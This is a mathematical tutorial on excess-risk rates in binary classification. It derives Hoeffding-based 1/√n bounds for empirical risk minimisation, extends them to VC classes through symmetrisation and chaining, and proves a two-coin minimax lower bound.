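# Slow and fast excess-risk rates in classification: from Hoeffding's 1/√n to variance-based rates near 1/n

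## What is excess risk, and what does a rate of convergence measure?

Binary classification is the problem of predicting a yes-or-no label from an object's features, such as whether an email is spam or whether a scan shows a tumour. A learning algorithm, or learner, uses past cases with their correct labels to produce a classifier, which is a rule for labelling new cases. Statistical learning theory is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies how good such a rule can be and how many examples are needed to find one. The usual measure is excess risk, which is how much more often the learned rule errs than the best rule the learner could have picked. Excess risk shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows, and the rate of convergence is how fast it shrinks. General arguments give a rate of 1/√n. Under favourable conditions the rate improves to 1/n, and occasionally it is faster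 still.

### The set-up

An example is a pair (X, Y), where X stands for the features and Y, the label, is 0 or 1. An unknown probability distribution P generates the pairs, and the learner sees n of them, independent of one another and all from the same P. The label need not follow from the features. Two patients with identical scans can have different diagnoses, so the theory works with

η(x) = the probability that Y = 1 when X = x.

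A classifier g assigns 0 or 1 to every x. Its risk L(g) is the probability that g(X) ≠ Y on a new example. We can't compute L(g) without knowing P, but we can compute the empirical risk L_n(g), which is the fraction of the n training examples that g mislabels.

If η were known, we could predict 1 where η(x) > 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. This rule is the Bayes classifier g*, and no classifier has a lower risk. Its risk L(g*) is usually above zero, because even the best prediction at a point with η(x) = 0.7 is wrong 30% of the time.

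Searching all possible classifiers for one with the fewest training errors fails as a way to approach g*. *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, gives the standard reason. When the feature space is infinite, some classifier reproduces every training label and answers the opposite of g* everywhere else, so its empirical risk is zero but its true risk can be close to 1. The learner therefore fixes a class of classifiers in advance and searches only there. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses from this class a classifier ĝ with the fewest training errors. The best in class, g°, is a classifier in the class with the lowest true risk.

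ĝ differs from g° because of luck. On 10,000 examples, two classifiers with risks of 10% and 10.5% make 1,000 and 1,050 errors on average, but each count has a standard deviation of about 30. If their errors are independent, the worse classifier makes fewer errors about one time in eight. With a thousand candidates, there are many more chances for a mediocre one to look good.

Those numbers come from an example worth reusing, with a class of N = 1,000 classifiers, n = 10,000 training examples, and a tolerated failure probability of δ = 0.05 (95% confidence).

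### Three parts of the error

The risk of the learned classifier splits exactly:

L(ĝ) = L(g*) + [L(g°) − L(g*)] + [L(ĝ) − L(g°)].

The Bayes risk L(g*) comes from noise in the labels, and no learner can remove it. The first bracket, the approximation error, is the extra risk from restricting the search to the class. The second bracket, the excess risk or estimation error, is the extra risk from choosing a classifier based on a finite sample. Suppose that on new data g* errs 10% of the time, the best of the 1,000 classifiers 12%, and the one with the fewest training errors 13%. Then the approximation error is 2 points and the excess risk is 1 point. With the class fixed, more data can reduce only the excess risk.

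Rates of convergence concern the excess risk, and the same tutorial explains why. Estimating the approximation error requires knowledge of g*, and without assumptions about g* that error can fall arbitrarily slowly as the class grows. The estimation error, however, has a rate that holds without any such assumption.

Sources define excess risk differently, which can mislead readers. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, defines it as the gap in risk to the best measurable function, g*, so it includes the approximation error. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, also compare with g*, but their main results assume that g* belongs to the class. Then g° = g*, so comparing with either gives the same excess risk. Below, excess risk means L(ĝ) − L(g°) unless the text names g* as the comparison.

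### What a mistake costs relative to the Bayes classifier

The gap to g* has an exact formula. Fix a point x. A classifier that answers 1 there errs with probability 1 − η(x), and one that answers 0 errs with probability η(x). These two numbers differ by |2η(x) − 1|, and g* always takes the smaller. Where g agrees with g*, it loses nothing. Where it disagrees, it pays exactly |2η(x) − 1| more. Averaging over X gives

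L(g) − L(g*) = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{g(X) ≠ g*(X)} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not.

Suppose X equals a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, where η(a) = 0.9 and η(b) = 0.55. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 at both points. Predicting 0 at a adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the risk, and predicting 0 at b adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

| Answer at a | Answer at b | Risk | Gap to g* |
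|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 + 0.22 = 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.54 + 0.18 = 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 + 0.22 = 0.76 | 0.52 |

The best label at b is hard to learn, because it takes about 400 examples at b before a 55% majority is two standard errors from an even split. At a, a handful is enough. But a mistake at b adds less excess risk than a mistake at a. How fast excess risk can fall depends on the balance between these two effects, and the noise conditions behind the fast rates restrict how often η(X) is near 1/2.

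The formula does not carry over unchanged to g°. Subtracting the identity for g° from the identity for g gives

L(g) − L(g°) = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · (1{g(X) ≠ g*(X)} − 1{g°(X) ≠ g*(X)}) ],

and the bracket can be negative at points where g is right and g° is wrong. Two classifiers can therefore disagree on a large part of the space and still have nearly equal risks, because their gains and losses cancel. With g* in the class, the second indicator vanishes and no such cancellation occurs.

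### Measuring the size of a class

A finite class is measured by the number of classifiers it contains, N, which enters most bounds through its natural logarithm, log N (about 6.9 for N = 1,000). Many useful classes are infinite, and the standard measure of their size is the VC dimension V, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. V is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

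Thresholds on the real line are the simplest case. A threshold classifier outputs 1 for x ≥ t and 0 for x < t. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it t lies. With two points, no threshold can label the left one 1 and the right one 0, so V = 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. Intervals, which output 1 inside [s, t] and 0 outside, can produce all four labellings of two points. They cannot produce every labelling of three points, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so V = 2. Finite unions of intervals can label any finite set of points in any way, so their VC dimension is infinite.

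The definition also applies to finite classes. Labelling V points in every possible way takes 2^V different classifiers, so V is at most log₂ N for a class of N classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers, V is at most 9.

If the guarantee has to cover all distributions at once, a class is learnable exactly when V is finite. Hanneke and Moran (2026) state this classical result, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Michel Talagrand, in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*. If V is finite, the best rate that holds over all distributions is of order n^(−1/2), and if V is infinite, the worst-case excess risk does not go to zero.

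### What a rate costs in data

If the excess risk is C/√n for some constant C, reaching a target ε takes (C/ε)² examples, so halving ε quadruples the number needed. If the excess risk is C/n, it takes C/ε examples, and halving ε only doubles the number. Massart and Nédélec cite Alexandre Tsybakov's result that ERM can also achieve intermediate rates n^(-a), for a range of exponents a between 1/2 and 1. With C = 1, the numbers of examples needed are as follows.

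| Target excess risk | Rate 1/√n | Rate n^(−2/3) | Rate 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 |

In the running example, both rates depend on log(N/δ)/n. Here log(N/δ) = log(20,000) ≈ 9.9 and n = 10,000, so the ratio is about 0.00099. Up to constants, a fast rate gives an excess risk of about this size, 0.1%, and a slow rate gives about its square root, 3.1%.

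Constants can matter more than the exponent at realistic sample sizes. A bound of 100/n is worse than 1/√n until n passes 10,000. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) settles the best possible rate for VC classes up to constants, but the constant in its theorem is 2 · 10⁸. Even for V = 1, δ = 0.05 and a perfect classifier in the class, the theorem guarantees an error below 100% only after about 1.6 billion examples. Its purpose is to establish how the excess risk depends on n, V and δ, and nobody expects the algorithm to need that much data. A rate describes how quickly excess risk falls as n grows, and it takes a separate argument to determine how large the excess risk is at a given n.

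### On average, or with high probability

The training data are random, so ĝ and its excess risk are random too. A bound in expectation limits the average excess risk over all the samples the learner might have drawn, while a high-probability bound limits the excess risk for all but a fraction δ of those samples.

A bound on average excess risk is not interchangeable with one that holds with high probability. A learner whose excess risk is zero on 98% of training samples and 50 percentage points on the other 2% has an average excess risk of 1 point, but no bound that holds with 99% confidence can be below 50 points. In general, if the average is r, Markov's inequality gives only a bound of r/δ with probability 1 − δ, which is 20r at δ = 0.05. A good high-probability bound depends on δ through log(1/δ) instead, which is about 3 at the same δ.

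*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of bound for the related problem of predicting a number under squared error. The first holds in expectation. The second holds at one confidence level, which the algorithm receives as an input. The third holds along the whole tail, for every small δ, with a single algorithm that does not know δ. Integrating a bound of the third kind over δ gives a bound in expectation, but the converse fails because some algorithms are optimal on average and not in the tail.

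### All distributions, or one

A rate also depends on which distributions it covers. The shortest example has a class of just two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0". Let every label be 1 with probability 1/2 + γ, whatever the features. ERM is then a majority vote, and if the vote goes the wrong way the identity above puts the excess risk at 2γ. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expectation, caps the probability of a wrong vote at e^(−2γ²n). So the expected excess risk is at most

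2γ · e^(−2γ²n).

For a fixed γ, this bound falls exponentially as n grows. With γ = 0.05 it is 0.07% at n = 1,000 and about 2 · 10⁻²³ at n = 10,000. For a fixed n, the bound is largest at γ = 1/(2√n), where it is about 0.6/√n. At n = 10,000 the worst distribution has γ = 0.005, and the bound is 0.6%. At n = 1,000,000 the worst γ is ten times smaller. The bound for each distribution falls exponentially, but the largest bound over all distributions falls only like 1/√n, because a different distribution is the worst one at each sample size.

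Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) built a theory on this difference in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. A uniform rate holds for every distribution with the same constants, while the constants in a universal rate may depend on the distribution. For example, Hanneke and Xu (2025, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*) list a uniform rate of n^(−1/2) and a universal rate of e^(−n) for ERM over a finite class.

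Bousquet and colleagues argue that the universal view is closer to practice. Someone who trains on growing samples from one source and plots the test error sees the curve of a single distribution. To see the uniform rate, they would have to repeat the experiment on many sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size. The argument is fair, but a universal rate can depend on quantities the learner does not know. In the two-classifier example, the exponent contains γ², and the learner does not know γ. With 10,000 examples, the learner can calculate a numerical limit on the error from a uniform bound, but not from a guarantee of exponentially fast convergence with constants that depend on P.

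Most of the theory of fast rates keeps the guarantee uniform, but over a smaller set of distributions. The minimax rate for a set is the best worst-case rate that any learner can achieve over it. For classes of VC dimension V that contain g*, Massart and Nédélec report a minimax rate of order √(V/n) when P is otherwise unrestricted, and call this point of view "over-pessimistic". If the set includes only distributions whose labels g* predicts without error, the order drops to V/n. With V = 9 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the two rates are 3% and 0.09%.

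## How does Hoeffding's inequality become a bound on expected excess risk?

For a classifier g chosen before seeing the data, the empirical risk L_n(g) is an average of n independent zeros and ones, with a 1 for each training example that g mislabels, and its expectation is L(g). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this average is far from L(g). To bound expected excess risk, we must also extend this result to the classifier that ERM picks after seeing the data, and convert the bound on a probability into a bound on an expectation.

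### The inequality and its proof

Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality in 1963. Let Z₁, …, Z_n be independent draws of a variable Z that takes values in [0, 1] and has mean μ, and let Z̄ be their average. Then for every t > 0

P(Z̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Downward deviations obey the same limit, so a deviation of at least t in either direction has probability at most 2e^(−2nt²).

The proof goes through the moment generating function of Z̄ − μ, which is the expectation of e^(s(Z̄−μ)) as a function of s. The exponential helps because it turns a sum of independent terms into a product. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

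P(Z̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−st) · E[e^(s(Z̄−μ))] = e^(−st) · (E[e^(u(Z−μ))])^n, with u = s/n.

Hoeffding's lemma gives E[e^(u(Z−μ))] ≤ e^(u²/8) for every u, so the right-hand side is at most e^(−st + s²/(8n)). Setting s = 4nt minimizes this bound and gives e^(−2nt²).

The proof discards information about the variance of Z when it uses Hoeffding's lemma. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive the lemma from the function ψ(u) = log E[e^(u(Z−μ))]. Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at u = 0. The second derivative ψ″(u) is the variance of Z under a reweighted distribution, which multiplies the probability of each value z by e^(uz) and then rescales the total to 1. Z still lies in [0, 1] under this distribution, so its variance is at most 1/4. Integrating ψ″(u) ≤ 1/4 twice gives ψ(u) ≤ u²/8.

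This step uses only the range of Z. A classifier's errors have variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at a risk of 10% and about 0.01 at a risk of 1%. The lemma replaces both with 1/4, so the final inequality is the same for a very accurate classifier as for one that guesses by coin flip. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, reports that no one improved Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them. Such factors reduce the tail probability, but typical deviations are still of order 1/√n.

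Setting 2e^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_n(g) − L(g)| ≤ √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.0136, so the training error of one fixed classifier is within 1.4 percentage points of its risk with probability at least 95%. Solving the same formula for n gives a sufficient sample size. *Statistical Learning Theory* (Hajek and Raginsky, 2019) opens with the example of estimating a coin's bias, where log(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses are enough for an accuracy of ε. For an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence, 18,445 tosses are enough.

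### Why one application does not cover ĝ

We cannot apply this inequality to ĝ. ERM chooses ĝ using all n examples, so the training errors of ĝ are not independent draws with mean L(ĝ).

Suppose each of the 1,000 classifiers in the running example has a risk of exactly 50%, and their errors are independent. Each training error then has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The lowest of the 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so ĝ has a training error near 48.4%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 0.6% that a classifier fixed in advance has a training error 1.6 points or more below its risk, but a gap of about that size is typical for ĝ.

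In their tutorial, Bousquet and colleagues explain the problem in terms of bad samples. Each fixed classifier has a set of training samples on which its empirical risk is misleading, and that set has probability at most δ. The sets differ between classifiers, and for a large class they can together cover almost every sample.

The repair is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to all N classifiers, it gives

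P(some g in the class has |L_n(g) − L(g)| ≥ t) ≤ 2N · e^(−2nt²).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

|L_n(g) − L(g)| ≤ √(log(2N/δ)/(2n)).

ĝ is a member of the class, so the inequality covers it, however ERM chose it. In the running example the right-hand side is 0.0230. Going from one classifier to 1,000 raises the limit only from 1.4 points to 2.3, because N enters through its logarithm. Up to a constant factor, log N is the number of bits that it takes to name one member of the class, about 10 bits for 1,000 classifiers.

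The union bound still holds if the classifiers get unequal shares of the failure probability δ. Bousquet and colleagues give each classifier g a share p(g), with the shares adding up to 1. The upper limit on L(g) − L_n(g) is then √((log(1/p(g)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)). If someone expects one classifier to do best and gives it half of δ, its limit is 1.4 points, against 2.2 points with equal shares. The shares have to be set before the data arrive, since otherwise one could always give all of δ to ĝ.

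### From deviations to excess risk

Adding and subtracting the two training errors splits the excess risk into three brackets:

L(ĝ) − L(g°) = [L(ĝ) − L_n(ĝ)] + [L_n(ĝ) − L_n(g°)] + [L_n(g°) − L(g°)].

ĝ has the fewest training errors in the class, and g° is in the class, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. Dropping it leaves

L(ĝ) − L(g°) ≤ [L(ĝ) − L_n(ĝ)] + [L_n(g°) − L(g°)].

The bracket for ĝ is the amount by which its training error falls below its true error, and the bracket for g° is the amount by which its training error exceeds its true error. Neither is larger than the largest deviation in the class, so the excess risk is at most 2 · max |L_n(g) − L(g)|. In the running example this gives 2 × 0.0230 = 0.046, so with 95% confidence the true error of ERM is at most 4.6 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier in the class.

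The factor 2 is larger than necessary. g° depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its bracket directly, without a union bound. If we allow each bracket a failure probability of δ/2, the bounds are 0.0230 for ĝ and 0.0136 for g°, and the total falls to 0.037.

Dropping the middle bracket can loosen the bound by more than the factor 2. In the example where every classifier has a risk of 50%, the excess risk is zero whichever one ERM picks. The bracket for ĝ still averages about 1.6 points, and the middle bracket averages about −1.6 points, which cancels it exactly. Without the middle bracket, the bound can't fall below about 1.6 points.

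### Integrating the tail

These limits hold with probability 1 − δ. To bound the average excess risk instead, one can use a formula that Bousquet (2003), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, lists among the basic tools. If D is never negative, then

E[D] = ∫₀^∞ P(D ≥ t) dt.

Let D be the largest deviation, max |L_n(g) − L(g)|. The union bound gives P(D ≥ t) ≤ 2N·e^(−2nt²), but the right-hand side is far above 1 for small t. Integrating it over t ≥ 0 bounds E[D] by N√(π/(2n)), which is 12.5 in the running example, even though D can't exceed 1. The integrand should therefore be min(1, 2N·e^(−2nt²)).

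The two expressions inside the minimum are equal at t₀ = √(log(2N)/(2n)). Below t₀ the integrand is 1, which contributes t₀. Above t₀, the factor t/t₀ is at least 1, and multiplying the integrand by it makes the integral easy to compute:

∫_{t₀}^∞ 2N·e^(−2nt²) dt ≤ (1/t₀) ∫_{t₀}^∞ t · 2N·e^(−2nt²) dt = 1/(4n·t₀).

Adding the two parts and substituting for t₀ gives

E[D] ≤ √(log(2N)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n·log(2N))).

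For N = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the two terms are 0.0195 and 0.0013. The second is small because the tail shrinks quickly beyond t₀, so converting the confidence bound into a bound on the expectation adds little. Doubling the sum gives an expected excess risk of at most 0.042.

### A maximal inequality without the factor 2

A different argument more than halves this number. It starts from the fact that g° is fixed in advance, so L_n(g°) is on average exactly L(g°) and the bracket for g° has expectation zero. That leaves

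E[L(ĝ) − L(g°)] ≤ E[L(ĝ) − L_n(ĝ)] ≤ E[M], where M = max over g of (L(g) − L_n(g)).

M involves deviations in one direction only, and it enters once instead of twice.

To bound E[M], go back to the moment generating function and skip the tail probabilities altogether. For any s > 0, Jensen's inequality gives e^(s·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(sM)]. The exponential of a maximum is one of the N exponentials, so it is at most their sum. By Hoeffding's lemma, each of the N terms has expectation at most e^(s²/(8n)). Hence

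e^(s·E[M]) ≤ N·e^(s²/(8n)), and so E[M] ≤ (log N)/s + s/(8n).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(8n·log N), which yields

E[L(ĝ) − L(g°)] ≤ √(log N/(2n)).

In the running example this is 0.0186, or 1.9 percentage points. The argument applies to any N sub-Gaussian variables, so the classifiers need not be independent. A variable is sub-Gaussian if its moment generating function is no larger than that of a normal variable with some variance σ². The expected maximum of N such variables is at most σ√(2 log N), and Hoeffding's lemma gives σ² = 1/(4n) for the empirical risk.

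The 1.9-point bound on E[M] is fairly tight, since E[M] is about 1.6 points in the example with 1,000 independent classifiers at 50% risk. Any large improvement in the excess risk bound must therefore come from improving the step that replaces ĝ's deviation with the maximum, or from classifiers whose errors vary less than a coin flip.

| Guarantee, N = 1,000 | Formula | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
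|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation of one fixed classifier, 95% | √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) | 0.0136 | 0.0014 |
| Excess risk of ERM, 95% | 2√(log(2N/δ)/(2n)) | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| Expected excess risk, tail integration | 2 · E[D], with E[D] bounded as above | 0.042 | 0.0042 |
| Expected excess risk, maximal inequality | √(log N/(2n)) | 0.019 | 0.0019 |

A hundred times more data makes every entry ten times smaller. Enlarging the class has a much smaller effect. Going from a thousand classifiers to a million raises the last bound at n = 10,000 from 0.019 to 0.026.

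### Infinite classes: counting labelings

For an infinite class, N is infinite and these bounds are useless. But n training examples have only 2^n possible labelings. The growth function S(n) is the largest number of different labelings the class can produce on n points. Thresholds on the line produce n + 1 labelings of n points, and intervals produce n(n+1)/2 + 1. For n = 10,000, these counts are 10,001 and about 50 million, out of 2^10,000 possible labelings.

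The VC dimension V limits this count. The growth function S(n) equals 2^n up to n = V. Beyond that, a lemma due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and separately to Sauer and Shelah, gives S(n) ≤ (en/V)^V, which is polynomial in n. Therefore log S(n) is at most V·log(en/V).

We still can't replace N with S(n). Two thresholds that label the training sample identically have the same empirical risk, but their true risks may differ if new examples can fall between them. The maximum of L(g) − L_n(g) is therefore still over infinitely many values.

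Symmetrisation removes the true risk from the problem. Imagine a second, independent sample of n examples, the ghost sample, which exists only in the proof. Since L(g) is the expected empirical risk of g on the ghost sample, the expected maximum of L(g) − L_n(g) is at most the expected maximum of the difference between the two empirical risks. Now swap each training example with its ghost partner on the toss of a fair coin. All 2n examples come from the same distribution, so the swaps leave the distribution of that maximum unchanged. Splitting the difference into its two halves then gives

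E[M] ≤ 2 · E[ max over g of (1/n) Σ σᵢ · 1{g(Xᵢ) ≠ Yᵢ} ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expectation on the right is the Rademacher average of the class, and it measures how well the class can match random signs. It involves only the behaviour of each g on the n training points.

Hold the training data fixed, so that only the signs are random. At most S(n) different sums remain, and the maximal inequality applies with S(n) in place of N. The result is

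E[L(ĝ) − L(g°)] ≤ √(2·log S(n)/n) ≤ √(2V·log(en/V)/n).

At n = 10,000 the bound is 4.3 percentage points for thresholds, 6.0 for intervals, and 12 for a class known only to have V = 9. Relative to the finite case, symmetrisation introduces a factor of 2, and V·log(en/V) replaces log N.

A bound that holds with high probability needs only a small extra term. Replacing one training example changes every L_n(g), and therefore M, by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with this property, M exceeds its expectation by more than √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. In the running example, this adds 1.2 points for any class, for a total of 13 points when V = 9. The older proof applies the union bound directly to tail probabilities on the double sample, and its constants give about 26 points.

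### Chaining removes the logarithm

The union bound is as large as it would be if the labelings deviated independently, but their deviations are correlated. Neighbouring thresholds disagree on only one of the 10,000 training examples, so their empirical risks rise and fall together. Chaining uses this correlation to get a smaller bound.

For each k, we choose a small set of labelings such that every labeling in the class disagrees with one of them on at most a fraction 4^(−k) of the training examples. For thresholds, about 4^k labelings are enough, however large n is. David Haussler proved that for every class of finite VC dimension V, the logarithm of the number needed is at most a constant times V·(k + 1), again however large n is.

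Now reach each classifier by a chain of approximations, starting from a single labeling at k = 0 and moving to finer sets one step at a time. At step k the two successive approximations differ on at most a fraction of about 5 · 4^(−k) of the examples, so the signed average of their difference has a standard deviation of about 2^(−k)/√n, up to a constant. The maximal inequality over all possible links at that step gives a constant times

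2^(−k) · √(V(k + 1)/n).

The number of links grows with k, but their size shrinks fast enough to keep the total bounded. The sum of 2^(−k)·√(k + 1) over all k ≥ 1 is about 1.7, so the total over the whole chain is a constant times √(V/n), with no logarithm of n. This matches the order of the minimax rate that Massart and Nédélec report. They attribute the extra logarithm in Vapnik's first bounds to direct combinatorial counting.

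The chained bound's large constant is a serious drawback. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, wrote out an explicit version with a leading factor of 24. For V = 9 and n = 10,000, it gives 158%, which guarantees nothing, while the bound with the logarithm gives 12%. They calculated that the chained bound becomes the smaller of the two only when n is around 10^335 times V.

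Leboeuf and colleagues' own improvement keeps the logarithm and tightens another step. Once the training and ghost samples are pooled, the number of a classifier's errors that fall in the training sample follows a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution of the number of marked items in a draw without replacement. They computed its tail exactly instead of using an exponential bound, and they also tuned the size of the ghost sample. For V = 50, n = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and a classifier with no training errors, their bound on its risk is 16.5%, compared with 37.0% from Vapnik's bound. At a million examples, with a training error of 10%, their bound on the gap between risk and training error is still more than 30 times smaller than the chained bound.

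### Where the square root comes from

All these bounds contain n under a square root because Hoeffding's exponent is −2nt². The union bound multiplies e^(−2nt²) by N, or by a count of labelings. With N, the product becomes small once 2nt² exceeds about log N, which gives t ≈ √(log N / (2n)). A smaller count, a better constant or a tighter step from tail bounds to averages changes only the factor multiplying 1/√n.

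Using the true variance of a classifier's errors in the exponent, as Bernstein's inequality does, would not by itself give a rate faster than 1/√n. A classifier with a risk of 10% has errors with variance 0.09 at every sample size, so its training error still has a standard deviation of 0.3/√n.

Chaining comes closest to avoiding the 1/√n rate, because it uses the small variance of the difference between two similar classifiers. Links between similar classifiers contribute far less than 1/√n to the bound. But the chain begins with links between classifiers that disagree on a constant fraction of the examples, and these contribute √(V/n) however small the other contributions are. Removing them would require knowing in advance that ĝ is close to g°, which Hoeffding's inequality does not imply.

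## Is the 1/√n rate a fact about learning or a weakness of the proof?

The 1/√n rate is both a fact about learning and a weakness of the proof. For every learner and every sample size n, there is a distribution on which the expected excess risk is at least a constant times 1/√n. On many distributions ERM does far better, but the proof from Hoeffding's inequality still gives 1/√n because it bounds the excess risk using the largest gap between empirical and true risk over the class. That gap is of order 1/√n even when the excess risk is nearly zero.

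### A large deviation that does no harm

Suppose the features in the running example are 999 independent fair coin flips, and the label is always 1. The class contains one classifier that always answers 1, which has zero risk, and 999 classifiers that each repeat one of the flips, which each have a risk of 50%. With 10,000 training examples, ERM can pick a classifier other than the constant one only if one of the 999 flips is 1 in every example, so its expected excess risk is below 10^(−3,000). The maximal inequality gives an upper bound of 1.9 percentage points on the same excess risk.

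A better estimate of the maximum M can't close this gap. M itself averages about 1.6 points, because a few of the 999 useless classifiers have training error rates well below 50%. ERM still doesn't choose them, because the constant classifier makes no training errors.

One mediocre classifier is enough to keep the largest deviation at order 1/√n. The number of training errors of a fixed g has a binomial distribution. Pelekis and Ramon (2016), in *A lower bound on the probability that a binomial random variable is ...*, use a lower bound on its average deviation that Berend and Kontorovich proved. If L(g) lies between 1/n and 1 − 1/n, then

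E|L_n(g) − L(g)| ≥ √(L(g)(1 − L(g))/(2n)).

The largest deviation in the class is at least as large as the deviation of any one classifier, so the same lower bound applies to E max |L_n − L|. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.35 percentage points if some classifier in the class has a risk of 50%, and 0.21 percentage points if one has a risk of 10%.

The one-sided maximum M has the same limitation. Compare any g in the class with g°, and let D be the difference between their errors on one example, which is 1, 0 or −1. The deviations L(g) − L_n(g) and L(g°) − L_n(g°) both average zero, so the larger of the two averages half the expected distance between D̄, the sample mean of D, and E[D]. Mattner (2003), in *Mean Absolute Deviations of Sample Means and Minimally Concentrated Binomials*, shows that for any variable with a finite mean this distance is at least E|D − E[D]|/√(2n). Hence

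E[M] ≥ E|D − E[D]|/(2√(2n)),

which is again of order 1/√n unless D is nearly constant.

### What the range of the loss leaves out

Hoeffding's inequality treats every classifier's errors as if they had the largest possible variance, 1/4. For a classifier with a risk of 1%, this overstates the standard deviation of the training error by a factor of about five.

The argument also treats ĝ and g° separately, although ERM compares them on the same examples. Suppose two classifiers each err 30% of the time and disagree on 1% of cases. Each training error has a standard deviation of 0.46 points, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points. On the other 99% of cases, both are right or both are wrong, so those examples don't affect which one ERM picks.

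Finally, the maximum runs over the whole class, including classifiers that ERM has almost no chance of choosing. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, identify this as the shortcoming of the ordinary Rademacher average, which measures the entire class even though the algorithm will probably pick a classifier with a small error. They conclude that it can give no error rate better than order 1/√n.

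Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound when we apply it to one pair of classifiers at a time. If each label in the example with 999 flips is now 0 with probability 10%, independently of the features, the constant classifier has a risk of 10% and each flip still has a risk of 50%. For each flip, D lies between −1 and 1 and averages 0.4. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given flip therefore makes no more training errors than the constant classifier with probability at most e^(−n·0.4²/2) = e^(−800). Summing over the 999 flips gives an expected excess risk below 10^(−344), even with noisy labels.

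If the two risks differ by Δ, the exponent is −nΔ²/2, which is large in magnitude only if Δ is well above 1/√n. So the classifiers that could plausibly have a lower sample error than the best one are those whose risk is within about 1/√n of its risk.

### Two coins

The earlier class of two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0", is the simplest example of this difficulty. Suppose the label is 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε/2 or 1/2 − ε/2, regardless of the features. The learner has to work out from the data which probability is the true one, and choosing the wrong classifier gives an excess risk of ε.

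ERM is again a majority vote. If the coin favours 1, the number of 1s has mean n/2 + εn/2 and a standard deviation of about √n/2. The majority is therefore wrong with probability about Φ(−ε√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expected excess risk is approximately

ε · Φ(−ε√n).

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, we expect 5,050 ones with a standard deviation of 50. The majority is wrong about 16% of the time, so the expected excess risk is about 0.0016.

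With a much smaller ε, the vote is close to a guess but a wrong answer adds little excess risk, and with a much larger ε, a wrong answer adds more but is very rare. Setting z = ε√n turns the formula into z·Φ(−z)/√n, which is largest at z ≈ 0.75, where it is about 0.17/√n. At n = 10,000, the worst coin has ε = 0.0075, and the expected excess risk is 0.0017. Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.6/√n for the same two classifiers, which is the right order but about three and a half times too large.

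### Why no learner does better

To rule out a learner that beats the majority vote, take any learner and let a be the probability that it answers 0 when the coin favours 1, and b the probability that it answers 1 when the coin favours 0. Its expected excess risks on the two coins are εa and εb.

The total variation distance T between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Here they are the distributions of the n training labels under each coin. The event "the learner answers 1" has probability 1 − a under one coin and b under the other, so 1 − a − b ≤ T, which gives a + b ≥ 1 − T. If the two coins produce similar samples, T is small and the learner must often be wrong on at least one of them.

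To bound T, we use the Hellinger affinity A, which is the sum over all outcomes of the square root of the product of their two probabilities. It satisfies T ≤ √(1 − A²), and for independent draws the affinities multiply. For a single toss,

A = 2 · √((1 + ε)/2 · (1 − ε)/2) = √(1 − ε²).

For n tosses, A² = (1 − ε²)^n, which is at least 1 − nε², so T ≤ ε√n. The larger of the two expected excess risks is at least their average, so

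max(εa, εb) ≥ (ε/2)(1 − ε√n).

Choosing ε = 1/(2√n) makes the right-hand side 1/(8√n). At n = 10,000, the two coins then produce on average 5,025 and 4,975 ones, each with a standard deviation of 50. No procedure can reliably tell them apart, so the learner's expected excess risk is at least 0.00125 on at least one of them. The argument also covers learners that know ε or make random choices.

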